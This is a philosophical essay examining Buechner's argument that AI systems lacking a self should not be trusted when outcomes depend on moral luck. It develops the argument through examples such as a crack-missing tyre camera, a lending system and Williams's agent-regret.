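# Trusting AI systems when outcomes depend on moral luck

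## What moral luck is and what it means to trust

Moral luck occurs when the correct moral judgement of an agent depends on factors outside the agent's control. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in a pair of articles in the 1970s, with people in mind. It also arises for AI systems, because people give them tasks whose results depend partly on chance. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, argued that people should not trust such systems when moral luck is involved, and remarked that almost nobody had written about moral luck and AI. Assessing his claim requires theories of luck and trust.

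His own illustration is a neglected tyre. Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, both fail to have their tyres inspected, and each has a blowout. Anna's car comes to rest on an empty verge and nobody is hurt. Ben's car strikes a pedestrian and kills her. Neither driver had any control over who was standing near the road, and up to the moment of the blowout nothing separates them: same neglect, same excuse, same worn rubber. Yet the usual reaction is to judge Ben far more harshly than Anna. (Buechner tells the story of one man with two possible endings. Two drivers make the comparison easier to follow, and nothing else changes.)

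### The control principle and Nagel's puzzle

The harsh judgement of Ben conflicts with a principle that seems just as hard to give up, which is that people are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors in their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the control principle. It follows that two agents deserve the same moral assessment if the only differences between them lie outside the control of both. Everyday reactions support the principle. For example, a man will usually stop blaming a stranger for stepping on his toes once he learns that someone pushed her. By the same reasoning, Anna and Ben should get the same verdict, so we have to give up either the principle or the harsher reaction to Ben.

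The word "correct" matters in the definition of moral luck. Luck plainly affected what happened to Ben and how people react to him, but philosophers dispute whether it affected how much blame he deserves. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, gives the example of two drunk drivers who both swerve onto the kerb, where only one of them hits and kills somebody. This is a case of moral luck if and only if the driver who kills deserves more blame than the other. So two people can agree that Ben had terrible luck and still disagree about whether moral luck exists.

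Nagel argued that judging people by their intentions instead of outcomes does not remove luck from moral judgement. Adam Smith had defended judging intentions in the eighteenth century, and on his view Anna and Ben deserve the same judgement. But a person's circumstances help determine which intentions she ever has occasion to form. Judging people by what they would have intended in other circumstances doesn't remove luck either, because genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses, shape that too. All of these influences have causes that were in place before the person was born. Applying the control principle at every step shrinks the area of legitimate moral judgement to what Nagel called "an extensionless point".

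The puzzle is that a principle almost everyone accepts in small cases leaves nothing to judge when it is applied consistently. Nagel suspected that the puzzle has no solution. According to Hartman, Williams thought the result refuted the demand for a morality free of luck, while Galen Strawson concluded that nobody can be morally responsible for anything.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel sorted luck into four kinds, and one invented example can illustrate all four. Suppose a garage replaces its tyre inspector with a camera and an AI model that passes or fails each tyre from a photograph. The model tends to miss cracks in the sidewall.

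Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, and it separates Anna from Ben. It can also separate two identical copies of the model. If two garages each run a copy, and each copy passes a tyre with the same crack, one tyre could burst on an empty road and the other beside a bus stop.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations an agent faces. Nagel's example was a Nazi collaborator who might have led an exemplary life had his company moved him to Argentina in 1929. Hartman gives the milder example of a woman who would have driven home drunk from a party if her employer had not called her in to work that night. A copy of the tyre model could be lucky in the same way if it were only ever used at a garage that services new cars. Its record would be spotless because it would never have to assess a cracked tyre.

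Constitutive luck is luck in what an agent is like. One of Hartman's characters never drives drunk because a drunk driver killed her father when she was a child, and she did not choose the event that made her careful. Similarly, the tyre model misses cracks because cracked sidewalls were rare in its training photographs, which were outside its control.

Causal luck concerns how earlier causes determine what an agent does, so it is essentially the old problem of free will. The tyre model's trained parameters and the photograph it is given determine its verdict. Buechner raises the possibility that no action of an artificial agent is under its control, since each is the effect of programming. Adding randomness to the software would not obviously give the agent control. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a parallel point about people, that even if the laws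 of nature are only probabilistic, the way prior events bring about an action seems equally beyond the agent's control. Some philosophers think this category is redundant because circumstantial and constitutive luck together cover it.

In all four kinds, what counts as luck depends on the agent. The model had no control over its training photographs, but the person who chose them may have been able to avoid the flaw.

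### Reliance, trust and distrust

Before the camera arrived, a mechanic named Carl inspected the tyres, and Anna, chastened by her blowout, became his customer. On Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out, Anna relies on Carl when she makes plans that assume he did the inspection properly, even if she isn't certain that he did. People rely on objects in the same way. When an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed, but nobody has betrayed her.

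Anna trusts Carl when she relies on him to do the inspection and also regards it as something he owes her. If he skips it and signs the form anyway, she can fairly feel something stronger than disappointment.

Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they have argued for decades about what else it involves. Annette Baier thought it was reliance on the other person's goodwill. Holton thought the added element was a readiness to feel betrayed, which goes with treating someone as a person responsible for their actions. Margaret Urban Walker describes it as a normative expectation that someone ought to do something, rather than a prediction that they will. Katherine Hawley describes it as a belief that the person has a commitment to do it, whether or not that commitment is what motivates them. Walker's and Hawley's accounts come closest to the sense of trust at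 stake with machines, in which the trusted party has an obligation to do what it is trusted to do.

A good record does not supply this extra part. Buechner imagines that Jack has done a task every time Jill asked him to. Jack may have done it only because he felt like it, in which case he may refuse tomorrow. His record supports a prediction about him, but it gives Jill no reason to think he recognises any duty to her.

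Some theorists leave out the extra part and define trust as relying on someone because the risk looks low. On these risk-assessment accounts, people could trust a camera as easily as they trust Carl. Buechner grants this but thinks such accounts miss what people ordinarily mean by trust.

On her first visit, when she knew nothing about Carl, Anna withheld trust without distrusting him. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* describes the two attitudes as contraries rather than contradictories, which means that nobody can both trust and distrust the same person on the same matter, but someone can do neither.

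Now suppose Anna hears that Carl signs the forms without looking at the tyres. She comes to distrust him, meaning she judges him untrustworthy as an inspector, and she takes her car elsewhere. Carelessness is enough for distrust, even if she doesn't suspect him of malice. Incompetence is also enough, according to the list of grounds that D'Cruz takes from Trudy Govier.

Distrust also differs from merely not relying on someone. If Anna stays away because Carl is overbooked this week, she makes no judgement of his trustworthiness. Hawley observes, and D'Cruz repeats, that mistaken distrust calls for an apology, while a mistake about whether to rely on someone does not. Anna has wronged Carl a little and owes him an apology if she distrusted him over the rumour about the forms and it turns out to be false, but she has nothing to apologise for if it turns out only that he had a free slot after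 all.

Only part of this carries over easily when the camera is back in Carl's place. Anna can rely on the camera or decline to, but it is much less clear that she can trust or distrust it, since both attitudes seem to presuppose someone who can owe her something. The advice "do not trust AI systems" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people should withhold trust, which is justified if they simply don't know enough about the system, or that they should distrust it, which requires reasons to think badly of it.

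### Senses of responsibility

Calling Ben "responsible" can mean several different things. The weakest claim is that his driving caused the pedestrian's death, which is also true of the worn tyre, though nobody would blame the tyre.

Answerability, by contrast, means that others can rightly demand that a person explain and justify what happened. Ben is answerable because the pedestrian's family can ask him why he skipped the inspection, but the tyre is not answerable to anyone.

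How much Ben is to blame depends on how good his answer is. If a vandal had cut the tyre an hour after a proper inspection, Ben would still have caused the death and the family could still ask him to answer for it, but he would have a complete answer. As it is, his answer is poor, and so is Anna's. Michael Zimmerman, whose view Hartman lays out, separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. On Zimmerman's view, Ben is responsible for more than Anna because he is also responsible for a death, but he is no more to blame than she is. The outcome can therefore affect the scope of Ben's responsibility without breaching the control principle, at least as regards degree of blame.

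Legal liability concerns what a court can make someone pay or suffer, and it often depends heavily on outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tort law in the United States treats negligent people who cause harm differently from those who don't, and that criminal law there punishes murder differently from attempted murder. For at least some offences, however, the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for the attempt and the completed crime.

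A person can also be responsible for a task before carrying it out. Buechner makes this responsibility part of trust and distinguishes it from moral and legal responsibility, because someone can fail at an entrusted task without doing a moral wrong or breaking any law. Carl is responsible for the inspection in this sense from the moment he accepts the car.

If the camera approves a cracked tyre that later kills someone, it is causally responsible for the death in the same thin sense as the tyre. It is harder to say who, if anyone, is answerable or blameworthy for the approval. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when the victim seems to have a claim on some responsible party but nobody qualifies as one.

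### Three ways an AI system enters a moral-luck situation

An AI system can be the one that acts. The tyre camera passes a cracked tyre, and chance settles whether the result is a scare or a death. The question is then what anyone should think of the system, and whether the outcome should make any difference to that. ("Acts" is a loose word here. Buechner denies that artificial agents have agency in the full sense, because he thinks an intention requires a self.)

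An AI system can also judge a person whose record luck has shaped. An insurer's software that reads Anna's and Ben's accident histories will find a death in only one of them, though the two drivers were equally careless. Buechner describes a financial case in which a system compiles data on a man, finds a run of risky and foolish decisions, and classifies him as not competent to make sound ones. The man knows that he made all of them while under pressure at home and at work. The system reports him to a network of other systems, and he gets a low rating that affects things such as business loans. Buechner presents this as part of what he calls the converse problem of moral luck, in which an action looks worse from outside than to the person who performed it. In Nagel's terms, the pressure on the man looks like bad circumstantial luck.

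Finally, a person can deploy a system and be judged for what it happens to do. Two garage owners install the tyre camera after the same hasty trial. One owner's camera never has to check a dangerous tyre, while the other's passes a tyre that kills someone. The owners are the ones subject to moral luck, and the camera plays roughly the same role for them as the worn tyre does for Ben.

### Four positions and the questions that divide them

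One view is that people should distrust AI systems in moral-luck situations because such systems have no self, meaning that they cannot think of themselves as "I" and so cannot regard any action or duty as their own. Another view is that people should distrust them because they lack agent-regret, Williams's term for the regret a person feels at what they themselves brought about, even without fault. A third view is that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a car, and that trust and distrust are both the wrong attitudes to take towards it. A fourth view is that a machine can act as a surrogate for the people of an institution, so that trust in the machine is really trust in them.

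These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether an AI system can know that it was the one who acted. The argument from the missing self depends on the answer being no. The second is how much anyone can learn about a system from a good or bad outcome that was partly due to luck. This matters a great deal to those who would replace trust with reliance, because reliance depends on past performance. The third is how people judge machines, and the people behind them, once they know the outcome.

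## The argument that a system with no self should not be trusted

Jeff Buechner, a philosopher at Rutgers University-Newark, thinks people should not trust an artificial agent in a moral-luck situation because the agent has no self. "Artificial agent" is his term for software that performs tasks for people, and it covers large language models such as ChatGPT. He doesn't set the argument out in steps, but his 2025 paper supports this reconstruction:

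1. It is rational to trust an agent with a task only if the agent is responsible for the task and knows that it is.
2. An agent knows that it is responsible only if it understands the thought "I am responsible for this".
3. Understanding "I" takes acquaintance with one's own self.
4. No artificial agent can have a self, or even a simulation of one.
5. So no artificial agent knows that it is responsible for a task.
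6. So it is irrational to trust an artificial agent on its own account.
7. A working machine can, however, stand in for people who do know what they are responsible for. It can then be rational to trust the machine, because that is really trust in those people.
8. This exception lapses in situations of moral luck, and of what Buechner calls converse moral luck.
9. So in those situations it is irrational to trust an artificial agent.

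Steps 1 to 6 rule out trusting any machine, whatever it is doing. Moral luck matters only at step 8, where it removes the exception for machines that stand in for people.

### The five conditions of trust

Step 1 comes from a model of trust that Buechner developed with Herman Tavani. If Anna is the person who trusts, and Carl is the mechanic she trusts to inspect her tyres, the model has five conditions:

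- (i) Anna has a normative expectation that Carl will inspect the tyres, perhaps based on a reason or motive.
- (ii) Carl is responsible for doing what she expects of him.
- (iii) Anna is disposed to normatively expect that Carl will do it responsibly.
- (iv) Her normative expectation can be mistaken.
- (v) Once the first four conditions hold, she develops a disposition to trust him.

Buechner takes the idea of a normative expectation from P. F. Strawson but interprets it slightly differently from Margaret Urban Walker. For Walker, Anna expects that Carl ought to do the inspection, while for Buechner, Anna believes that she ought to have that expectation. Buechner's "ought" therefore applies to Anna, and Carl's obligation to her has to come from condition (ii). Walker made the same connection in *Moral Repair*, where she wrote that "Trust links reliance with responsibility" (quoted in the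 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book).

Only condition (ii) requires anything of Carl. As written, it requires him to be responsible for the inspection, but not to know that he is. Buechner adds the knowledge requirement when he explains the model, arguing that someone who acknowledges a task as his own can't get out of it later by claiming it was never his job.

For people, this addition is sensible. Suppose a new shop assistant's contract makes him responsible for locking the back door, but he hasn't read that paragraph. An owner who knew this would be foolish to go home without checking the door. But the assistant's knowledge matters because it leads him to lock the door, and a lock on a timer would close at six whether or not anyone knew whose job it was.

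So a defender of step 1 has to explain why knowledge matters when the task gets done without it. The obvious answer is that we can rely on anything, but can only trust someone who can recognise a duty. That is a fair account of trust, but it gives the owner no reason to stop relying on the timer.

Buechner's conclusion also doesn't follow from the model without his claims about the self. Tavani uses the same model in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* to argue that trust between people and artificial agents is possible, although he thinks a full answer has to distinguish several levels of trust.

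### Self-trust

Buechner later came to think that the five conditions were incomplete. Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, added two more. Condition (vi) puts Anna in Carl's place throughout the original five, so that she has normative expectations of herself and is responsible for meeting them. Condition (vii) simply gives the name "self-trust" to satisfying condition (vi). (In 2025 he counts each substitution separately and gets six extra conditions, but the content is the same.)

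Anna's expectations here are mostly about her later self. Buechner cites Ulysses and the Sirens to show that someone can have such expectations even if they are hard to live up to. The example is odd, since Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he did not trust his later self.

His first reason for adding self-trust is that a person who can't count on herself to do tomorrow what she thinks right today could hardly count on somebody else to do it. The second adapts Keith Lehrer's argument about competence. A student might apply a rule of logic correctly without understanding why it works. Her teacher, who understands the rule, can reasonably accept her conclusions, but the student can't. If somebody offers to explain the rule, she must first decide whether to trust the explanation, and that decision is only as good as her own reasoning. Trust in other people therefore presupposes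 some trust in oneself. In 2025 Buechner adds a third reason, that by trusting herself a person learns what it is to be the one who trusts.

A reviewer objected that someone too ill to drive may not trust herself to drive but may trust a friend to do it. Buechner answers that such a person still trusts herself to recognise when she is unfit to drive. That seems right, and it also shows that only modest self-trust is required.

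But these reasons all concern the person doing the trusting. The revised model implies that a machine that can't have self-trust can't trust anyone, but not that nobody can trust the machine. That further conclusion would require the self-trust conditions to apply to both parties. Buechner's 2020 paper offers a possible reason to apply them to both, since he describes trust there as a reciprocal relation with normative expectations on each side. But this is hard to reconcile with his own examples, in which passengers trust aircraft mechanics they will never meet. It would be strange if the passengers' trust depended on what the mechanics expected of them.

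### From no self to no grasp of responsibility

The tyre camera from the garage example illustrates steps 2 to 5. Suppose its software stores a full description of the system, including its serial number, location and date of installation. Call that description D. Buechner allows that the system can know that D passed a certain tyre this morning, but not that it is D. Adding the line "me = D" to its database wouldn't help, because the system would have to understand "me" to understand the line.

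He draws on John Perry's point that no amount of description adds up to the thought "I", and on Saul Kripke's claim that understanding "I" requires acquaintance with one's own self. The system might understand "D is responsible for inspecting this tyre". It could also print "I am responsible for inspecting this tyre", but "I" would mean no more to it than a pair of hash signs. A printed confession of some grave wrong would be equally empty, even though the system could understand a report that D had done the wrong.

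The same reasoning applies to normative expectations, since a system could hold one only if it knew that the expectation was its own. This affects a machine that decides whom to trust, such as a lending system, more than a machine that people trust.

An example from Buechner suggests why this might bother Anna. He asks readers to imagine a human being who can't be aware of himself but who fluently says that he is Fred Smith and would like to help with their tasks. Buechner thinks it would be irrational to trust this man, because the man would never ask himself whether he should take a task on. The example is persuasive, but perhaps because it is hard to imagine such a man getting anything done, whereas a camera that finds every crack does get its task done.

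He also describes an artificial agent that has a task to do for another agent. Because of a bug, it believes that the other agent is the one thinking about the task, concludes that the other agent should do it, and does nothing. In a similar case in his 2020 paper, a system in a network correctly works out which agent is due a penalty but does not realise that it is that agent. It therefore skips the job that would have cancelled the penalty, and the whole network fails at its work.

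These cases show why it can matter that a system keeps track of which agent it is. But they are malfunctions, and Buechner says the bug gives people a reason not to trust such agents unless they can establish that the agents won't make the mistake. A garage could test for this by running its camera alongside others for a month and checking whether it ever loses track of which tyres it is meant to inspect.

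### Could software imitate the missing standpoint?

An obvious objection is that software might simulate an understanding of "I", and that a good simulation would be enough. Buechner replies that programmers can simulate flowing water because they have equations for how it flows, but nobody has a comparable account of the self, so nobody knows what a simulation would have to reproduce. This is a good reason to think that nobody could deliberately write such a program today, but a weaker reason to think that no system could ever come to have the relevant features, since people build systems by training as well as by writing down equations.

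He also considers training a system on conversations between people who trust one another, so that it responds as though it had a first-person standpoint. He thinks people should trust it only in the narrow range of situations where its responses exactly match a person's. Outside that range, it would face the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying which facts are relevant to an action without checking all of them. A robot about to move a table in a room of 20 objects, each with five features, would face 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of features that the move might change. People somehow avoid this search, and he thinks that thoughts involving "I" and "now" help them do so.

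The calculation shows that exhaustive checking is hopeless, most clearly for a programmer who must write explicit instructions for each situation in advance. Buechner extends his claims about understanding to large language models, but he doesn't show that a system that learns from examples has to check exhaustively, and he admits that nobody knows how people avoid doing so.

### The premise in the unpublished manuscript

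This argument depends on step 4, that no artificial agent can have a self. Buechner says he won't argue for that step in the 2025 paper. He defends it in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Agents*, which he calls a forthcoming book in one place and lists as an unpublished manuscript in another.

Buechner sketches part of an argument about the self. When someone tastes vanilla ice cream, there is something the taste is like, and she also experiences the tasting as hers. Buechner asks what makes it hers. Some theorists say that a higher-level representation of the self does. He replies that this representation would then be another experience, and something would have to make it hers too. He concludes that the self must be part of every conscious experience, though not necessarily part of its content.

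Even if that is correct about human experience, it leaves open whether a program could have such a part. The manuscript is supposed to establish that it couldn't. He also appeals to Hilary Putnam's argument that there can be no computational account of human understanding, and says that philosophers have accepted it. That is too strong, because many philosophers still defend computational theories of the mind.

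Five years earlier, Buechner held a different view. In a 2020 paper, he called the computational realisation of a self "an open question" and said that the literature contained no argument that it was impossible. He conjectured that machines without a self could still enter into trust relations, as long as they had the concept of a self and reasoned competently with it. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but readers can't assess them until the manuscript appears.

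The premise could also rule out trust between people. In 2020 Buechner argued that trust is impossible if Derek Parfit was right that a person consists of connected memories and other psychological states, with no further self. Anna would then have no more of a self than the camera, and she couldn't trust Carl either. Buechner now distinguishes the self from personal identity, because a man with amnesia still knows that he is the one who has forgotten. His argument therefore depends less on whether Parfit was right, but it still requires that people have something machines can't have and that trust depends on it.

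The best repair is to replace the metaphysical premise with one about performance. An agent that can't reliably tell that it was the one given a task, or the one that acted, shouldn't be trusted with tasks where this matters. The new premise is weaker because it may be true of some systems and false of others, so the argument must drop the words "in principle". But the case of the confused agent does support it, and people can test it without settling what a self is.

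### The ticket machine

The exception in step 7 starts from Walker's idea that people rely on zones of default trust, places where a person knows "what to expect and whom to trust" (quoted in *Trust in Future IT Environments*). One example in Buechner's 2020 paper is the underground, where passengers on a crowded platform expect one another to leave enough room near the edge. They have never met, but each thinks the others have an obligation to do this.

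Diffuse default trust extends this attitude from strangers to institutions. A passenger can resent an airline for its dismal service without resenting any one employee, and she can trust it in the same way. She also trusts its mechanics because she trusts the personnel office to hire competent ones, and she trusts the managing director to oversee that office. Buechner compares this trust to the assumption that a bird can fly, which is reasonable until someone has grounds to think otherwise.

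Walker treats an airline's ticket machine as a surrogate for the people who work there. Buechner applies this to AI, arguing that a bank's software stands in for the people who run the bank, so a customer who trusts it to make a payment is trusting them. His reasons are that these people are legally responsible for the machine's faults, and morally responsible because customers see the machine's actions as those people's own.

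A surrogate doesn't need a self, but it must share the properties that matter to the work with the people it replaces. A human ticket clerk has to be conscious to do the job, but a machine can issue tickets without being conscious. An airline's ticket machine must be able to issue airline tickets, and it can't be used to buy concert tickets.

Buechner adds that a machine can be a surrogate only while it is working properly. A broken ticket machine is not a surrogate for anyone, and neither is an artificial agent that reasons fallaciously. This is a problem for his legal ground, because if people are responsible for their machine's faults, the machine must in some sense still represent them when it has faults.

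The tyre camera misses cracks in the sidewall, so on a strict reading it was never a surrogate for the garage, even during months when every tyre it saw was sound. Anna would have no way of knowing this. Buechner gives a real case in which language models in New York City told small business owners to do illegal things. An owner who asked for advice before anyone had noticed the problem would, like Anna, have had no way of knowing about it.

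A possible repair is to let Anna treat the camera as a surrogate by default, until she has good reason to think it is faulty. If the flaw later becomes apparent, her trust will have been mistaken but not irrational, which condition (iv) allows.

Buechner also contradicts himself on whether it can be rational to trust a machine. In section 4.2, where he discusses experiments by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, he says that on the revised model it is never rational to trust a digital agent, and that a machine can't acquire self-trust by being a surrogate for somebody who has it. But in his conclusion he says that, on the same model, it is sometimes rational to trust a machine that has surrogate status.

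The conclusion is the better of the two. Conditions (vi) and (vii) require the person who trusts to have self-trust, and Anna does. If trust in a surrogate is really trust in the people it stands for, the trusted party has self-trust too, because those people do. Either way, the machine doesn't need it. Buechner would have to give up the flat denial in section 4.2, but he could keep his claim that a machine can't be trusted in its own right, since that claim depends on whether the machine knows it is responsible.

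### Moral luck as a clash of standpoints

Following Nagel, Buechner presents moral luck as a clash between two ways of looking at an action. From the first-person standpoint, Ben's neglect of his tyres was up to him, and he is responsible for it. From the objective standpoint, it was an event like any other, with physical causes he did not control. If people are responsible only for what they control, he is not responsible for anything he does. Buechner thinks there is no neutral position from which to settle the matter, because each standpoint distorts what is visible from the other.

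On his view, an artificial agent has only the objective standpoint. It therefore never experiences the clash, and in this sense the problem of moral luck doesn't arise for it. A language model trained on enough philosophy could discuss the problem fluently without experiencing the clash.

Moral luck is still a problem in judging machines. People have to decide whether a camera whose mistake kills someone deserves a worse judgement than an identical camera whose mistake does no harm. That question doesn't depend on whether the camera feels torn about what it did.

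The larger difficulty is that the argument so far implies nothing about trust. A pocket calculator never experiences the clash either, and that is no reason to doubt its sums. Buechner needs a further premise, something like the claim that it is irrational to trust an agent in a moral-luck situation unless the agent can see the situation from both standpoints.

He gives two reasons that might support it. One is that an artificial agent can't understand the sentence "I performed a morally good action". But this repeats the general argument about "I" and would apply equally to a machine that counts change. He himself introduces his discussion of moral luck as a corollary of his earlier claims.

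The other reason is that a language model that draws on philosophical papers denying free will might infer that nobody controls anything, and go on to make inferences that undermine people's trust in it. Buechner asks whether its designers should keep such papers away from it. A system that dropped its duties after reading philosophy would be untrustworthy, but so would a person who did the same, and in both cases the evidence would be how they behaved afterwards.

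It is also unclear how much the second standpoint helps anyone judge the case. If there is no neutral ground between the standpoints, as he says, a person who finds both compelling has no method for reaching the right verdict on Ben. She may be more troubled by the case than a machine would be, but that doesn't by itself make her better at judging it.

The best way to repair the argument is to narrow its premise to jobs that involve deciding how much to blame someone for an action. Doing such a job well requires considering how things looked to that person, including what they believed and what they were struggling with, so an agent that can't do this shouldn't be trusted with the job. This narrower premise is plausible, and it would support Buechner's conclusion for some systems that judge people, but not for the tyre camera, which only has to find cracks.

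### Is the lack of a standpoint an excuse?

Buechner considers the objection that it is unfair to hold the missing standpoint against a machine that could never have had one, and compares the machine with a man who has dementia. The man pushes a rude shop assistant, who falls and is seriously injured. Most people would say that he isn't responsible, because he can't understand what he did. Buechner argues that it would still be irrational to entrust him with a task, and that anyone who does so "should have known better" if he fails.

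The comparison is too sweeping, because someone in the early stages of dementia may water the plants perfectly well. But it does separate the question of whether an agent has an excuse for failing from the question of whether it was sensible to trust the agent in the first place.

Buechner says that people should not blame an artificial agent that fails in this way. His argument therefore mainly supports withholding trust, since distrust would require a further reason to think badly of the machine.

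### The jogger

Buechner believes he has found a second problem of moral luck, which philosophers have overlooked. In the first, which he takes from Nagel, an action that seems wrong from the first-person standpoint seems acceptable from the objective one. In the second, the converse problem, an action that seems acceptable to the agent seems wrong from the objective standpoint.

His example is a man who runs fast along a crowded pavement. The man notices that he is tired and a little off balance, but he feels confident that he can still avoid people. He then knocks over an elderly man, who breaks a hip. Seen objectively, Buechner says, the runner did something badly wrong. The runner thinks that it was only mildly wrong, because he felt that he had enough control and that the collision shouldn't have happened. If he had been lucky and nobody had crossed his path, the objective verdict would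 still have been that he acted badly, while he would have considered himself foolish and nothing worse. (Only this lucky version strictly fits the definition, since after the collision the runner agrees that he did something wrong.)

Luck makes its difference here in an unexpected place. The objective verdict is the same whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is the runner's own verdict that improves when he happens to miss everybody. A machine confined to the objective standpoint would judge him by the risk he took, as the control principle demands. That looks like a reason to prefer the machine's judgement. (Buechner isn't entirely consistent about this, since he also mentions the broken hip to explain why the objective verdict is so severe.)

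The runner's first-person view is also not very reliable. He was tired and unsteady, and he overestimated his control. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that AI might be more stable than the human self, which can be "self-serving". Buechner replies that this concerns personal identity, not the self as he defines it. That may be right, but the runner's confidence is self-serving in the ordinary sense, and his first-person view adds nothing else to the facts.

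### The borrower

The case of the borrower whom a system classified as incompetent with money is stronger, because his first-person standpoint includes a relevant fact. He knows he was under pressure when he made the foolish decisions in his records.

Buechner concedes that a human assessor might well have reached the same verdict. But a human, he says, can take up a first-person standpoint or set it aside, while a machine never has one. The machine can't understand the man's reasons for acting as the man himself understands them. Buechner concludes that people should be wary of trusting it in converse cases like this one and in ordinary cases of moral luck.

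Suppose Dora and Emil each took out four reckless loans last year. Dora's son was in hospital at the time and her employer was closing down, whereas Emil just likes to gamble. A system given only the loans will rate them the same. If the dates of the hospital stay and the closure are added to Dora's file, the system can tell the two apart. It was missing facts about her circumstances, which can be recorded without using the first person.

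A machine should be able to do this on Buechner's own account. He allows that an artificial agent could understand "The rainstorm rained on Jeff Buechner", though not "It rained on me", and "Dora was under pressure in March" should be no harder to understand than the first. A human loan officer starts in much the same position, because she doesn't share Dora's first-person standpoint either. She finds out about the hospital because Dora tells her or because she thinks to ask.

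The case as described therefore calls for more information. But even a complete file may leave something out, as Buechner's example of a holiday flat suggests. He describes software that picks a summer rental purely on price because it can't imagine staying there. Imagination may matter for loans too, since a loan officer who has been through a terrible year herself may understand how a sensible person comes to sign a foolish loan. The best way to repair his argument is to say that a record can list the pressures on Dora without showing how hard it was to choose well under them, and that only someone who can imagine being in her place can judge this.

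That might be true of some judgements, particularly about blame, but it is less convincing for lending. A bank can use other customers' records to estimate how people behave once a crisis has passed, and its estimate may be better than what a loan officer imagines. Sympathy can also mislead her, as it would if she imagined being the runner and came to share the runner's confidence.

The system in the lending example also confuses whether the man is likely to repay a loan with whether his record shows him to be incompetent. If he is still under pressure, a prediction that he is unlikely to repay may be accurate even though he has just had bad circumstantial luck. If the pressure is over, his old decisions are weak evidence about his next one. Either way, his record alone doesn't justify calling him incompetent. The mistake is inferring what he is like from what he did, and people make it all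 the time.

So the borrower has a good reason not to trust this particular system to judge him fairly, because it assesses his competence without the facts that would explain his behaviour. But the same reason would apply to a human assessor who worked from the same file and never asked him anything.

### Why should the surrogate exception lapse?

A lender could still say that the borrower should trust its software as a surrogate for its staff. Buechner says that moral luck brings "a new dynamics" between people and machines, and that someone needs to examine whether surrogacy still holds. He then concludes that trust would be irrational because artificial agents have no grasp of normative expectations and understand only objective descriptions. But the same was true of the ticket machine, which was still a surrogate.

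His two grounds for surrogacy still seem to hold when luck is involved. If the tyre camera passes a cracked tyre and a pedestrian dies, the people who run the garage are as responsible for the machine's faults as they were the day before. The pedestrian was there by chance, but someone chose to install the camera. Customers arguably most need people to be responsible for the machine when the outcome is bad.

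Step 8 therefore needs a separate argument. The best candidate starts from the requirement that a surrogate share the properties that matter to the work, though Buechner leaves open which properties those are. Consciousness doesn't matter for issuing tickets, but it may matter for assessing borrowers, because part of a good loan officer's job is to weigh excuses. If weighing excuses requires a first-person standpoint, then software without one can't stand in for the loan officer, just as a machine that can't print tickets can't stand in for the clerk.

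This would explain why the exception lapses in some cases, but fewer than Buechner wants. Finding cracks doesn't involve weighing anyone's excuses, so the tyre camera can remain a surrogate however its mistakes turn out. Whether the lending software can be a surrogate for the loan officer depends on what was missing from the borrower's assessment. If only information was missing, the lender can get it by asking him what was going on in his life when he made those decisions. But if the assessment lacked a standpoint, nothing added to his file will make the software a fit surrogate.

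## Whether a system that cannot regret should be distrusted

Buechner's case against trusting machines depends on a premise about the self that he has not yet defended in print. Someone arguing that we should distrust AI systems in situations involving moral luck can avoid that premise by starting from how decent people react when they cause harm.

### The driver who moves on too quickly

In his essay "Moral Luck" (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Anyone who hears of the death can wish it hadn't happened, but only the driver can regret it as something he did. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver may also act on it by trying to make some kind of amends to the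 family, even though nothing he could offer would compensate them.

Williams proposed a test to distinguish agent-regret from the mere recognition that somebody ought to compensate the victim. Suppose an insurer has compensated the victim, using premiums that someone else paid. If knowing this would settle the agent's unease, he sees the harm as a loss that someone had to cover. That is a sensible attitude to a dented bumper, but something would be missing in a driver who felt that way about running over a child.

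Williams thought the driver's friends would be right to comfort him by saying that he couldn't have stopped in time. But he also thought we would have some doubt about a driver who moved "too blandly or readily" to the position of a spectator. People would doubt him because of how he took the death, even though everyone agrees that he drove well.

A similar doubt could apply to a machine. Suppose Carl inspects a tyre properly and passes it, but it bursts because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and a cyclist dies. If Carl shrugs and calls the next customer, Anna may wonder whether to leave her car with him again. The tyre camera in his place would go straight on to the next photograph after any death.

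One argument for distrusting AI systems starts from the idea that a trustworthy person is willing to take responsibility for bad outcomes, including those that were partly bad luck. That willingness makes people careful in ways that no rule requires, and it assures others that someone will face them if things go wrong. AI systems lack it, so on this argument they lack a mark of trustworthiness in the situations where it matters most, and people should distrust them. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of the self, because it would still apply to a machine that could think of itself as "I" but didn't mind what it had done.

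### Owning more than one's fault

A feeling is not obviously a reason to trust anyone, so Williams's remark is not enough to support the argument. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, turns the remark into a claim about character. She describes two lorry drivers who have both put off a brake inspection, which makes an accident ten per cent more likely. One kills a child. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels that he must do something for the child's family. The other reads about the accident in the newspaper, books a brake repair and drives the same day without difficulty.

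Wolf thinks the two drivers deserve equal blame, as the control principle implies. Yet we would be appalled if the first reacted like the second, and we would worry about the second's state of mind if he reacted like the first. She explains that people recognise a nameless virtue, a willingness to answer for what one does, on a generous view of what that includes. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it isn't clear she was at fault. A bystander who made the same offer would be kind but slightly puzzling. Wolf considers it a virtue partly because it resembles generosity and partly because it shows that a person accepts that her actions have effects she can't control.

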